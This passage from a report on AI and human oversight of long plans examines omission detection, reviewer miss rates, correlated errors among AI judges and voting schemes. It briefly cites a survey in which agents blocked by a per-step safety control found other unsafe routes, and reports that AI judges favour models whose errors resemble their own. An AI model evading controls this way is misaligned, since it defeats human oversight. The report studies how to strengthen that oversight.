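The share of omissions that models found depended heavily on the prompt. They found 31% when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the possible types of error, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. When asked specifically about omissions, they found 90%, but they also reported something missing in half of the sound explanations.

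To see what this could mean for a long plan, imagine dividing 3,000 steps into 100 sections, ten of which lack something important. If the rates from the moral explanations applied, the results would be:

| Prompt | Incomplete sections flagged | Complete sections flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 3 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 15% |
| Types of error described | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 31% |
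| Specific question about omissions | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 17% |

Asking the specific question finds about one more incomplete section than giving the description of error types, but also raises 27 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile for a factory's fire safety but not for its car park. The rates may be quite different for plans, where many necessary steps are routine and a checklist can supply them.

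Omissions also make the published scores harder to interpret. A reviewer can't identify a missing step by its number, so exact-step accuracy has no obvious meaning unless annotators assign the omission to a neighbouring step. In the server plan, the error could be that step 4 leaves out the personal folders or that a separate step for copying them is missing. In PDDL, this distinction doesn't matter because a missing step leaves a later precondition or the goal unmet, and VAL reports that like any other failure.

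### Steps that are sound alone but not together

The trip to Fort Lauderdale would still have exceeded its $1,200 budget if the agent had read the price correctly and booked the same flat. The flights at $596 and the accommodation at $634 are each reasonable, but together they cost $1,230. A reviewer that judges each step separately can therefore approve every step of a plan that can't work.

Small errors can add up in the same way. Suppose a building plan has 3,000 steps that cost $1,000 each on average, and the reviewer accepts any estimate within 5% of the true cost. If every estimate is 4% too low, all 3,000 pass, and the project ends up about $120,000 over its estimated cost. In a ten-step project with the same average cost and the same standard for review, the overrun would be only about $400.

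The number of possible conflicts between steps grows faster than the number of steps. Ten steps form 45 pairs, and the two steps in any pair might need the same crane on the same day or depend on incompatible assumptions. A plan of 3,000 steps has about 4.5 million pairs. If reviewers divide that plan into 100 sections of 30 steps and read each section separately, only about 43,500 pairs, or 1%, will fall within a single section. This is a reason not to treat a long plan as just a series of short ones.

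Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, and planners usually put related steps close together, so the 1% will include far more than 1% of the conflicts. Software can also check many joint limits exactly. A spreadsheet adds up 3,000 costs as reliably as ten, and a calendar program can find every double booking of a crane. For these checks, the plan needs to state its costs, dates and equipment in a form that the software can read, with the correct units. Adding up the costs would not have revealed the wrong price for the flat in Fort Lauderdale.

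Controls that act on one step at a time can fail in a related way. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which a control blocked 94% of AI agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated the study, but the survey ranks safety over whole plans among the most important open problems.

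### Whether checking skill carries over

Plan steps may be less checkable than steps in mathematics, so a reviewer's skill at mathematics may only partly carry over to plans. The direct evidence is encouraging but narrow. Rahman and colleagues' small reviewing model handled scientific work outside its training, and most critics in DeltaBench did better on other subjects than on mathematics. But code and science problems usually have right answers, and agent records contain error messages and results. Neither test involved plans on which competent experts might disagree.

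Formal plans give less reason for confidence. Sarrof and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models were better at checking plans than at writing them, but still did poorly, and a 2025 study in which models struggled to check their own plans. Both studies used models that are now old. Sarrof and colleagues trained a separate model for each version of each puzzle, so their own experiments don't test transfer between fields.

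Other evidence concerns how well models generate plans in new domains, which is a different skill from checking them. Belcamino and colleagues trained a small language model on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, but none were valid on two domains it hadn't seen. Replacing the names of objects and actions with arbitrary symbols also sharply reduced the share of valid plans, even though the logic of the problems was unchanged. The model seems to have relied on familiar patterns, while the plan validator VAL could check plans from any of these domains equally well.

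*Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu et al., 2026) compares two ways of training a model. The first rewards correct final answers to mathematics problems. The second rewards responses to open-ended requests, using a reward model, a second network that scores whole responses according to learned human preferences.

| Training | Score on a mathematics test | Win rate on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
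| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with answers checked | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Open-ended requests, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on open-ended requests improved mathematics results almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also improved open-ended answers, but less than half as much as training on open-ended requests did. If skill at checking transferred in the same way, a reviewer trained only on mathematics would be underprepared for business or building plans. But the win rate for open-ended answers measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's, and a model could learn to write attractive plans without learning to find faults in them.

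In the same study, Yin and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics problems using the reward model's scores instead of the correct answers. It scored 78.8%, close to the 79.8% from exact checking. The reward model was not given the correct answers, but its scores were still good enough to teach mathematics. It may have learned something about correctness from human preferences, though those preferences could well have included judgements of mathematical answers. Reviewing real-world plans would require skill to transfer in the opposite direction, from exact subjects to open-ended ones.

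## How people check long procedures and large changes

People already check very long pieces of work, from programs with thousands of lines to the commands that control spacecraft, and researchers have measured some of what they miss. The share of errors people miss does not reliably stay the same when the work is longer or its errors are rarer, as the clean-plan formula assumes it does.

### Larger changes to a program

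In a 2019 experiment, Baum et al. asked 50 people, most of them professional developers, to review three changes to a text editor. The researchers had planted most of the errors in these changes.

| Lines shown | Errors | Average share found | Average time | Time per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3 | 59% | 8 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 233 | 10 | 35% | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 490 | 9 | 35% | 24 minutes | 3 seconds |

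Because the errors differed between changes, Baum et al. also compared how often reviewers found a single type of error, passing values to a function in the wrong order. Reviewers found the one such error in the 31-line change 76% of the time, and the two in the 490-line change 38% and 32% of the time.

Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the drop, even though everyone reviewed the small change first. People who reviewed the 490-line change last found its swapped values about as often (36%) as people who reviewed it second (34%).

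Haste is a more likely explanation. The large changes had about 8 and 16 times as many lines as the small one, but reviewers spent only about three times as long on them. The people who took longest also tended to find the most errors. If lack of time causes much of the decline, reviewers may not miss a larger share of errors in a long plan, provided their time grows with its length. Baum et al. couldn't tell whether the large changes overloaded people or just made them put in less effort.

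The miss rate didn't keep rising with length. Detection was still 35% at 490 lines, whereas a straight line through the results for 31 and 233 lines would put it below 5%. The 233-line change had more complicated logic, which may have hidden some further effect of length.

Small changes also do better in studies of everyday code review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a study in which larger changes did worse on every measure of effective review. It also quotes a developer who felt unable to review more than 50 lines well.

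### Reviewing what an AI wrote

The main problem with AI-written code may be that nobody looks at it, and errors in unread code are missed however good the reviewers are. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the AI-written ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest.

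People seem to put more effort into AI-written code than human-written code when they review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review by people for AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, most of whom started with less trust in AI-written changes and gave more weight to the size of the change.

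*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no sign that accepted changes from AI agents introduced more bugs than accepted human changes. We can't infer from this what share of errors reviewers caught, because developers may give agents easier work.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that varied the length of AI answers. Its 24 participants read answers to 15 reasoning questions and judged whether each was correct. Seven answers had a wrong conclusion. The researchers estimate that participants recognized these as wrong 25% of the time when they were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long.

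This is very weak evidence about long plans. The answers had between 42 and 150 words, so even the longest would fit on half a page. The seven wrong answers were split into three groups of only two or three, and the margins of error overlap. The medium-length answers may have contained more obvious mistakes.

### Attention during a long review

A reviewer's miss rate can also change partway through a review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants to review five short code files. Two contained an error, and the researchers randomly chose which of the two came first and which last.

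According to the documentation in one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 received a discount, but the code did not apply it at level 2. When this file came first, 61% of participants found the error, compared with 36% when it came last. The code in the other file overcharged British customers for shipping. Participants found that error 52% of the time when the file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance.

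The first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most participants didn't think a file's position had affected what they found, so reviewers may not notice their own attention slipping. Fregnan and colleagues also looked at 219,476 pull requests on GitHub and found that later files received fewer comments, after allowing for the number of lines changed.

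The experiment is also a rare direct test of whether one person's misses are independent. Of the 106 participants, 26 found both errors and 30 found neither. If the misses were independent, we would expect about 25 and 29. This supports the third premise, but only for two unrelated errors in a single piece of code. It can't show whether some plans are harder to review throughout.

Psychologists call a decline in detection over a long watch a *vigilance decrement*. In the experiment by Baum et al., participants found an average of 3.7 errors in the first of the two large reviews and 3.0 in the second, but they also stopped after 21 minutes instead of 30. They found slightly more errors per hour in the second review, so they seem to have given up sooner rather than become worse at spotting errors. People may do the same in a long review.

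Mind wandering may matter most when there is little to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

### When errors are rare

People often miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiments, in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

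A better planner could therefore make a human reviewer worse at finding errors. The tests in this field contain far more errors than a good plan would. About one in six steps in PRMBench is wrong, and Baum et al. planted so many errors that one participant remarked on how bad the code was. Miss rates from these tests may underestimate the miss rates for plans in which only one step in 50 or 200 is wrong.

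In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. They separated *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. They missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms.

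The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published. Caruso and colleagues had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons because the original papers reported too little data. Few of the studies they included used targets that appeared in fewer than 1% of trials.

The effect did not appear in some experiments. In studies of face matching and road hazards, it appeared only when participants were told after each trial whether they had been right. People learn from this feedback that "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer. Across all the search studies, the effect was larger with feedback than without it. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and they began to count more doubtful cases as targets.

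Someone reviewing a factory plan may wait months to learn whether a step was wrong. Such a reviewer might show a smaller effect than people in the laboratory, or might start objecting to harmless steps because real errors are so scarce.

We can work out how much harm the effect could do. Suppose a better planner gets 0.5% of steps wrong instead of 2%, and the reviewer's miss rate doubles as a result. In a plan of 3,000 steps, the numbers would be:

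| Steps wrong | Errors before review | Miss rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 30% | 4.5 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 100% | 15 |

The better planner's plans still have far fewer errors after review. Even if the reviewer missed every error, fewer would remain than after the attentive reviewer checked the old planner's work. But someone who relied on the old miss rate would be overconfident, expecting half as many remaining errors as there really were. If misses are independent, the chance that a plan has no remaining errors would be about 1 in 8,000, rather than the 1 in 90 implied by the old miss rate.

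The reviewer would raise fewer false alarms, which would partly compensate. If the false alarm rate started at 5% and only the criterion moved, the standard model of signal detection implies that the rate would fall to about 0.8%, and the reviewer would flag about 23 correct steps instead of 149.

### Whether AI reviewers behave the same way

All these experiments tested people, so they don't show whether an AI reviewer's miss rate rises when errors become rare. AI reviewers may differ from people because a model that reviews each section in a fresh session can't learn from earlier, error-free sections that errors are rare, and models don't get bored. In PRMBench, the strongest general models found early and late errors about equally well, unlike the developers who missed the discount error when it came last.

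But AI reviewers do respond to expectations. In the physics study, telling them that wrong answers were correct made them flag far fewer flawed solutions. A prompt that describes the planner as highly reliable could have a similar effect, as could a long run of "no error" verdicts earlier in the same session.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by placing the same faulty section among other sections, of which 50%, 10% or 1% contained errors. Some models would review all the sections in one session, and others would start a new session for each one. If only the models working in one session missed the faulty section more often when errors were rare, starting new sessions would avoid the problem. Researchers would have to report false alarms as well as misses to distinguish a change in criterion from a loss of sensitivity.

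### Commands for spacecraft

Spacecraft operations come closer to a long real-world plan. Controllers send instructions to a spacecraft in command files, each of which can hold many commands. According to Meshkat and Bryant's *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (2013), NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory counts three things as command file errors: a mistake in a file, a mistake in preparing or delivering it, and a failure to send a file the spacecraft needed. The lab's error figures therefore include omissions, which most tests of AI reviewers leave out.

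Meshkat, in *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, compared a mission's monthly error counts with what the team was doing. Errors correlated at 0.57 with the number of files sent and 0.53 with how unfamiliar the operations were, but only 0.31 with the number of commands. NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) also describes the number of commands in a file as a minor factor.

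This suggests that the number of steps is a poor measure of risk, and that 300 unfamiliar steps could be more dangerous than 3,000 routine ones. The correlations don't prove it, though, because teams also tended to send more files in the months when their work was unfamiliar.

In Meshkat's model of one project, the chance of an error is 1.84% per file during early or critical phases and 0.78% during the quiet cruise between them. If errors in different files were independent, a batch of 100 files would have a 16% chance of being error-free in an early or critical phase and a 46% chance in cruise. These rates combine mistakes in writing the files with failures to catch them, so we can't derive a reviewer's miss rate from them. But a single error rate for a whole project would probably understate the risk in its most critical part.

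Better procedures seem to reduce command errors. After a series of these errors on four missions, the laboratory reviewed its whole process for sending commands. NASA's *Uplink Command Errors* (2005) reports that later missions had a lower error rate after the laboratory adopted nine recommendations. One of the two most important was to give every command a unique and clear identifier. The later missions may have differed in other ways, but the advice would take little effort to follow in any long plan.

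### Slower reading and shorter parts

Organisations have long tried to keep reviews short. Michael Fagan's classic rules for software inspection recommend inspecting about 125 lines of code an hour, in at most two meetings a day of two hours each. At about 500 lines a day, a team would need about 60 working days to inspect 30,000 lines.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends another popular limit, 200 to 400 lines per review. The limit is based on how many errors reviewers found per line, which is a poor guide to the share they missed, because large changes may contain more routine code and so have fewer errors per line to find.

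NASA's records allow a better check on such rules. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected data on 2,529 inspections of code, designs and other documents, although many records were incomplete. Inspections at NASA's recommended pace found 13.8 errors on average, compared with 6.5 for the rest. The inspections at the recommended pace also found more errors per page, but each error took more work to find.

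The benefit of a slower pace is less clear in newer data. For inspections from 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Teams also chose their own pace, and they may have slowed when a document obviously had many errors.

The data don't support NASA's two-hour limit on meetings. Reviewers found an average of 23.6 errors in meetings that went over the limit, compared with 7.1 in those that kept to it, and they also found more errors per page in the longer meetings. But this doesn't show that long meetings are better, because only 36 meetings exceeded the limit, and Shull and Seaman suspected that some of these were several short meetings recorded as one.

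*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase and colleagues, 2018) reports a small experiment on splitting the work. The 28 participants reviewed a change of about 100 lines that contained three planted errors. Half received it as one piece and half as two, divided by purpose. The group with one piece found 20 errors in total and the group with two found 17, which is not a meaningful difference. But the first group raised six false alarms and the second only one.

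Participants who received two pieces looked at more of the surrounding code, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. If the same happened with a 3,000-step plan, it would save a lot of work, because false alarms there can easily outnumber real errors. But 100 lines is short enough to review in one sitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting a very long plan would help people catch more errors.

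Dividing a plan can also separate the parts that a reviewer must compare to find an error. In the experiment by Baum et al., people with better working memory found more of the errors that could be found only by combining distant parts of the code, but they had no advantage with other errors. Someone who reviews one section of a plan may need a list of the dates, costs and assumptions that the section shares with the rest.

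Shorter sections might bring back the problem of rare errors. If 2% of steps are wrong and errors are spread evenly, 87% of 100-step sections contain an error, but only 18% of ten-step sections do. A person who judges each section would approve most of the short ones and might come to expect no errors.

An organisation could counter this by planting known errors in some sections and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to make people better at finding rare targets. Only including short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised the number of false alarms. Anyone who planted errors in a real plan would have to remove them all before work began.

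## When several reviewers miss the same errors

If each reviewer misses 30% of the errors in a long plan, two reviewers would both miss 9% and five would all miss 0.24%, provided the third premise holds and misses are independent. But people and AI models often overlook the same things, even when they work separately, so adding reviewers may help less than these figures imply.

### Why some errors survive every check

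Engineers had this problem when they tried to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting. Their argument applies equally to reviewers.

Some errors are easier to spot than others. Let θᵢ be the probability that a reviewer picked at random from some group misses error *i*. It might be 5% for a delivery dated 31 February and 100% for a missing permit that nobody in the group has heard of. If two reviewers from the group work separately, they both miss error *i* with probability θᵢ × θᵢ, or θᵢ². The share of all errors that both miss is the average of θᵢ² over the errors. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of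 their average, so:

share that both miss = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the share of errors that both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent. The variance is the extra share that both miss because some errors are harder to spot than others. It is zero only if all errors are equally hard to spot.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but they match slightly too often because both are tossed under the same condition each time.

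The effect can be much larger for reviewers. Suppose all the reviewers in a group miss the same fifth of the errors, and each misses 12.5% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%. The table compares these reviewers with independent ones on the 3,000-step plan from earlier, which has 60 errors.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if one error in five is invisible | Errors left, if independent | Errors left, if one in five is invisible |
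|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 5.4 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 1.6 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% | 0.15 | 12.0 |

If every step carries the same risk, the plan has about an 86% chance of being free of errors after five independent reviews. If some errors are invisible to all the reviewers, the chance is about 1 in 170,000, and adding a hundred more reviewers from the same group would hardly change it.

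A test that reports one miss rate per reviewer can't distinguish these two cases, because the rate is 30% in both. A test can distinguish them by having two reviewers check the same known errors. The second reviewer misses 30% of the errors the first one missed if their misses are independent, and 71% if one error in five is invisible to both.

The errors have to be known in advance, because comparing two reviewers' lists of flags can be badly misleading. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Someone could estimate the number of errors in a plan the same way, using the errors that appear on both lists. In the example with invisible errors, each reviewer finds 42, and about 36.75 are on both lists. The fish method gives 42 × 42 / 36.75, or 48 errors in the plan, of which the two reviewers have already found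 about 47. Because the method counts only errors that the reviewers are able to see, it suggests that fewer than one is left, when there are about 13.

A single model can also miss the same errors each time it reads a text. Park and colleagues' model missed 58% of omissions in all five runs, about three times the share expected if misses were independent across runs.

### Programs, power stations and medicines

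In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 separately written programs failed independently. Students at two American universities wrote the programs from the same specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

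Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, where about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, where fewer than one would be expected.

More than one student made the same mistake in the part of the program that decides whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these students checked only one of the two cases. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the pattern. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, since the student with the most experience of this kind of programming wrote a program with several of them.

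Knight and Leveson conclude that using several versions may be much less reliable than the formula that assumes independent failures predicts, though they don't conclude that it is useless. Their programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and the students were writing code rather than reviewing it. But if people who work separately make the same mistakes, they plausibly also overlook the same ones.

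The nuclear industry has had formulas for this since 1983, when Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published their handbook on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst judges how strongly one person's work depends on another's, for example because they work close together or use the same information. The analyst then uses the formula for that level of dependence to calculate the chance that the second person fails if the first has failed. In the table, *m* is the second person's miss rate when working alone.

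| Dependence | Chance of missing what the first person missed | If *m* is 30% | If *m* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *m* | 30% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*m*)/20 | 34% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*m*)/7 | 40% | 15% |
| High | (1 + *m*)/2 | 65% | 51% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Dependence raises the share of errors that both reviewers miss proportionally more when the reviewers are good. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of errors would both miss one error in 10,000, but with moderate dependence they would both miss about 15. Swain and Guttmann set the levels of dependence by expert judgement, so the formulas are better for seeing how much dependence could matter than for predicting a particular team's results.

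Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine. The second check is most useful if the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a study published in 2021, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. Only about 1% of the required double-checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result. The required checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors.

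An AI reviewer that can read an earlier reviewer's verdict is in much the same position as the second nurse. Hiding the verdict is easy and removes that source of dependence, but it doesn't help with errors that both reviewers would miss anyway.

### A million moves without a mistake

The best evidence for adding more checks comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made all of them correctly.

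MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, receives a correct strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and answers with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the question until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability *p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ), and the chance that all *s* steps are right is:

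(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If a single vote is right 99% of the time, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of two votes raises them to 99², or about 9,800 to 1. A lead of three gives about 970,000 to 1, and a lead of four about 96 million to 1. Each extra vote of lead lets the system handle a task about 99 times as long, so the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. For a 90% chance of a run with no errors, a lead of three is enough for 3,000 steps and a lead of four for a million.

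This is the strongest case for the hopeful inference, because splitting up the work and repeating each check made length almost irrelevant. But the formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the votes on it are independent. Meyerson and colleagues had evidence for this before they started. They had run the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times.

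The assumption that errors are independent was less accurate over the full million steps. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than this assumption predicted, especially when Meyerson and colleagues counted very long or badly formatted answers. MAKER discards those answers because they tend to come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong. Discarding them removed some of the shared errors, and the rest were too few for a wrong answer to win any vote.

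### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting stops working if the model is wrong more than half the time on even one step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With *n* pieces of each colour, it takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, working one move at a time and voting, could not reliably get beyond 11 pieces of each colour, which takes only 143 moves.

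Errors are spread differently in the two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces a side, it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. On those steps, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. For example, if the right answer gets 40% of the votes and the wrong answer 60%, the right one wins 40% of the time with a single vote, 23% of the time if the winner needs a lead of three votes, and 2% of the time if it needs a lead of ten.

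The same error often recurred. When o4-mini had to write out a long row of identical red pieces, it left one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi are numbered, which makes them easier to track, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help too.

The LEAD method got past the hard steps by having the model look ahead. It first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples match. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. LEAD then takes a vote on what these sequences imply for the current move. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles this way, compared with 28% without looking ahead and none without combining the different starting points.

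On its hardest step with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and always when it started two or three moves earlier. If reviewers behave in the same way, dividing a plan into overlapping sections could expose errors that repeated readings of the same section miss. But this takes more computation. For o4-mini with 12 pieces a side, LEAD used more than four times as many tokens as simple voting.

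Even unanimous answers could be wrong. In the puzzle with 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong move in 17 out of 17 answers so often that LEAD would almost never have finished. Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 answers for each step to find enough disagreement to trigger the look-ahead.

They also compared four models and found that the hard steps mostly differed from one model to another. A panel of different models might therefore succeed on steps where repeated votes from one model fail.

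MAKER and LEAD both test models on carrying out a known strategy, not on finding someone else's errors. Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness in a review. Two models that solve a problem separately can be wrong in many ways, so matching answers are some evidence that both are right. Two reviewers who both miss an error will always agree, because there is only one way to approve a step.

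### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike when the two models came from the same company, and also when both were more accurate, even if they came from different companies.

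Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. They compared models of similar ability from different developers, using a measure that adjusts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right.

The errors in a plan are the ones the planner failed to notice, so a reviewer similar to the planner may be especially likely to miss them. Goel and colleagues asked models to judge whether other models' answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy.

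*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provides about as much information as two independent judges because the judges share errors, and that adding judges beyond the fifth brings almost no benefit.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of correlated errors. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average vote is as precise as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. The paper's panel used five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with two prompts each to pick the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent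 ones. The formula's result describes the precision of an average vote, so it can't replace the number of reviewers in the earlier table.

Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

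Reviewers with a different design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifiers that score work against a list of criteria without writing reasoning. Language models agreed with the most confident errors of one classifier, Jev, 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

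Some of this apparent correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right will seem to have made the same error. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 20 proofs that human graders had passed and GPT-5 had rejected. In nine of them, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed.

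Wrong labels distort the results of accurate judges more, because those judges make few real errors. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong and each judge independently makes a mistake on 5% of items. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and two judges would appear to err together about five times as often as independent judges with that accuracy would. Hossain and colleagues tested their result by randomly changing up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation hardly changed. But they tested only the weaker panel, whose judges were right about 63% of the time. Wrong labels could therefore partly explain why better models appear to make more similar errors, although they can't explain why models so often choose the same wrong answer out of several.

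### Choosing reviewers that differ

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the reviewers come from one group. A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extends the theory to programs that teams develop with different methods, and shows that using different methods makes the programs less likely to fail together. For one reviewer from group A and one from group B, the share of errors that both miss is the average of θᴬ × θᴮ, which equals the product of the two groups' average miss rates plus the covariance of θᴬ and θᴮ. Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, this covariance can be negative. If the errors that are hard for one group are easy for the other, the two reviewers can miss fewer of the same errors than independent reviewers would.

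Suppose group A can't see one fifth of the errors, group B can't see a different fifth, and each reviewer misses 12.5% of the errors their group can see. Each reviewer's miss rate is still 30%. Two reviewers from different groups would both miss 5.9% of the errors, compared with 21% for two from the same group. On the 3,000-step plan, the mixed pair would miss about 3.6 errors instead of 12.8.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were much less correlated between a frontier model and an open-weight model, at only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But a weaker reviewer can add new information and still lower the accuracy of a majority vote. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models from different companies managed 93.3% on their own. On another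 dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

### Rejecting a step on any one objection

A majority vote is a poor rule for finding errors that most reviewers miss. If each of five readings independently has a 30% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only 16% of the time, but at least one will catch it 83% of the time. A panel can therefore find many more errors if a single objection is enough to stop a step.

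Huang and colleagues tested this rule on proofs of olympiad problems. They had a model read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as it found a mistake in any reading. In a set of 300 proofs, GPT-5-mini caught about 68% of the flawed ones with a single reading and 84% with the new procedure. Taking a majority vote over repeated readings made almost no difference, as with the small model that Pandit and colleagues tested.

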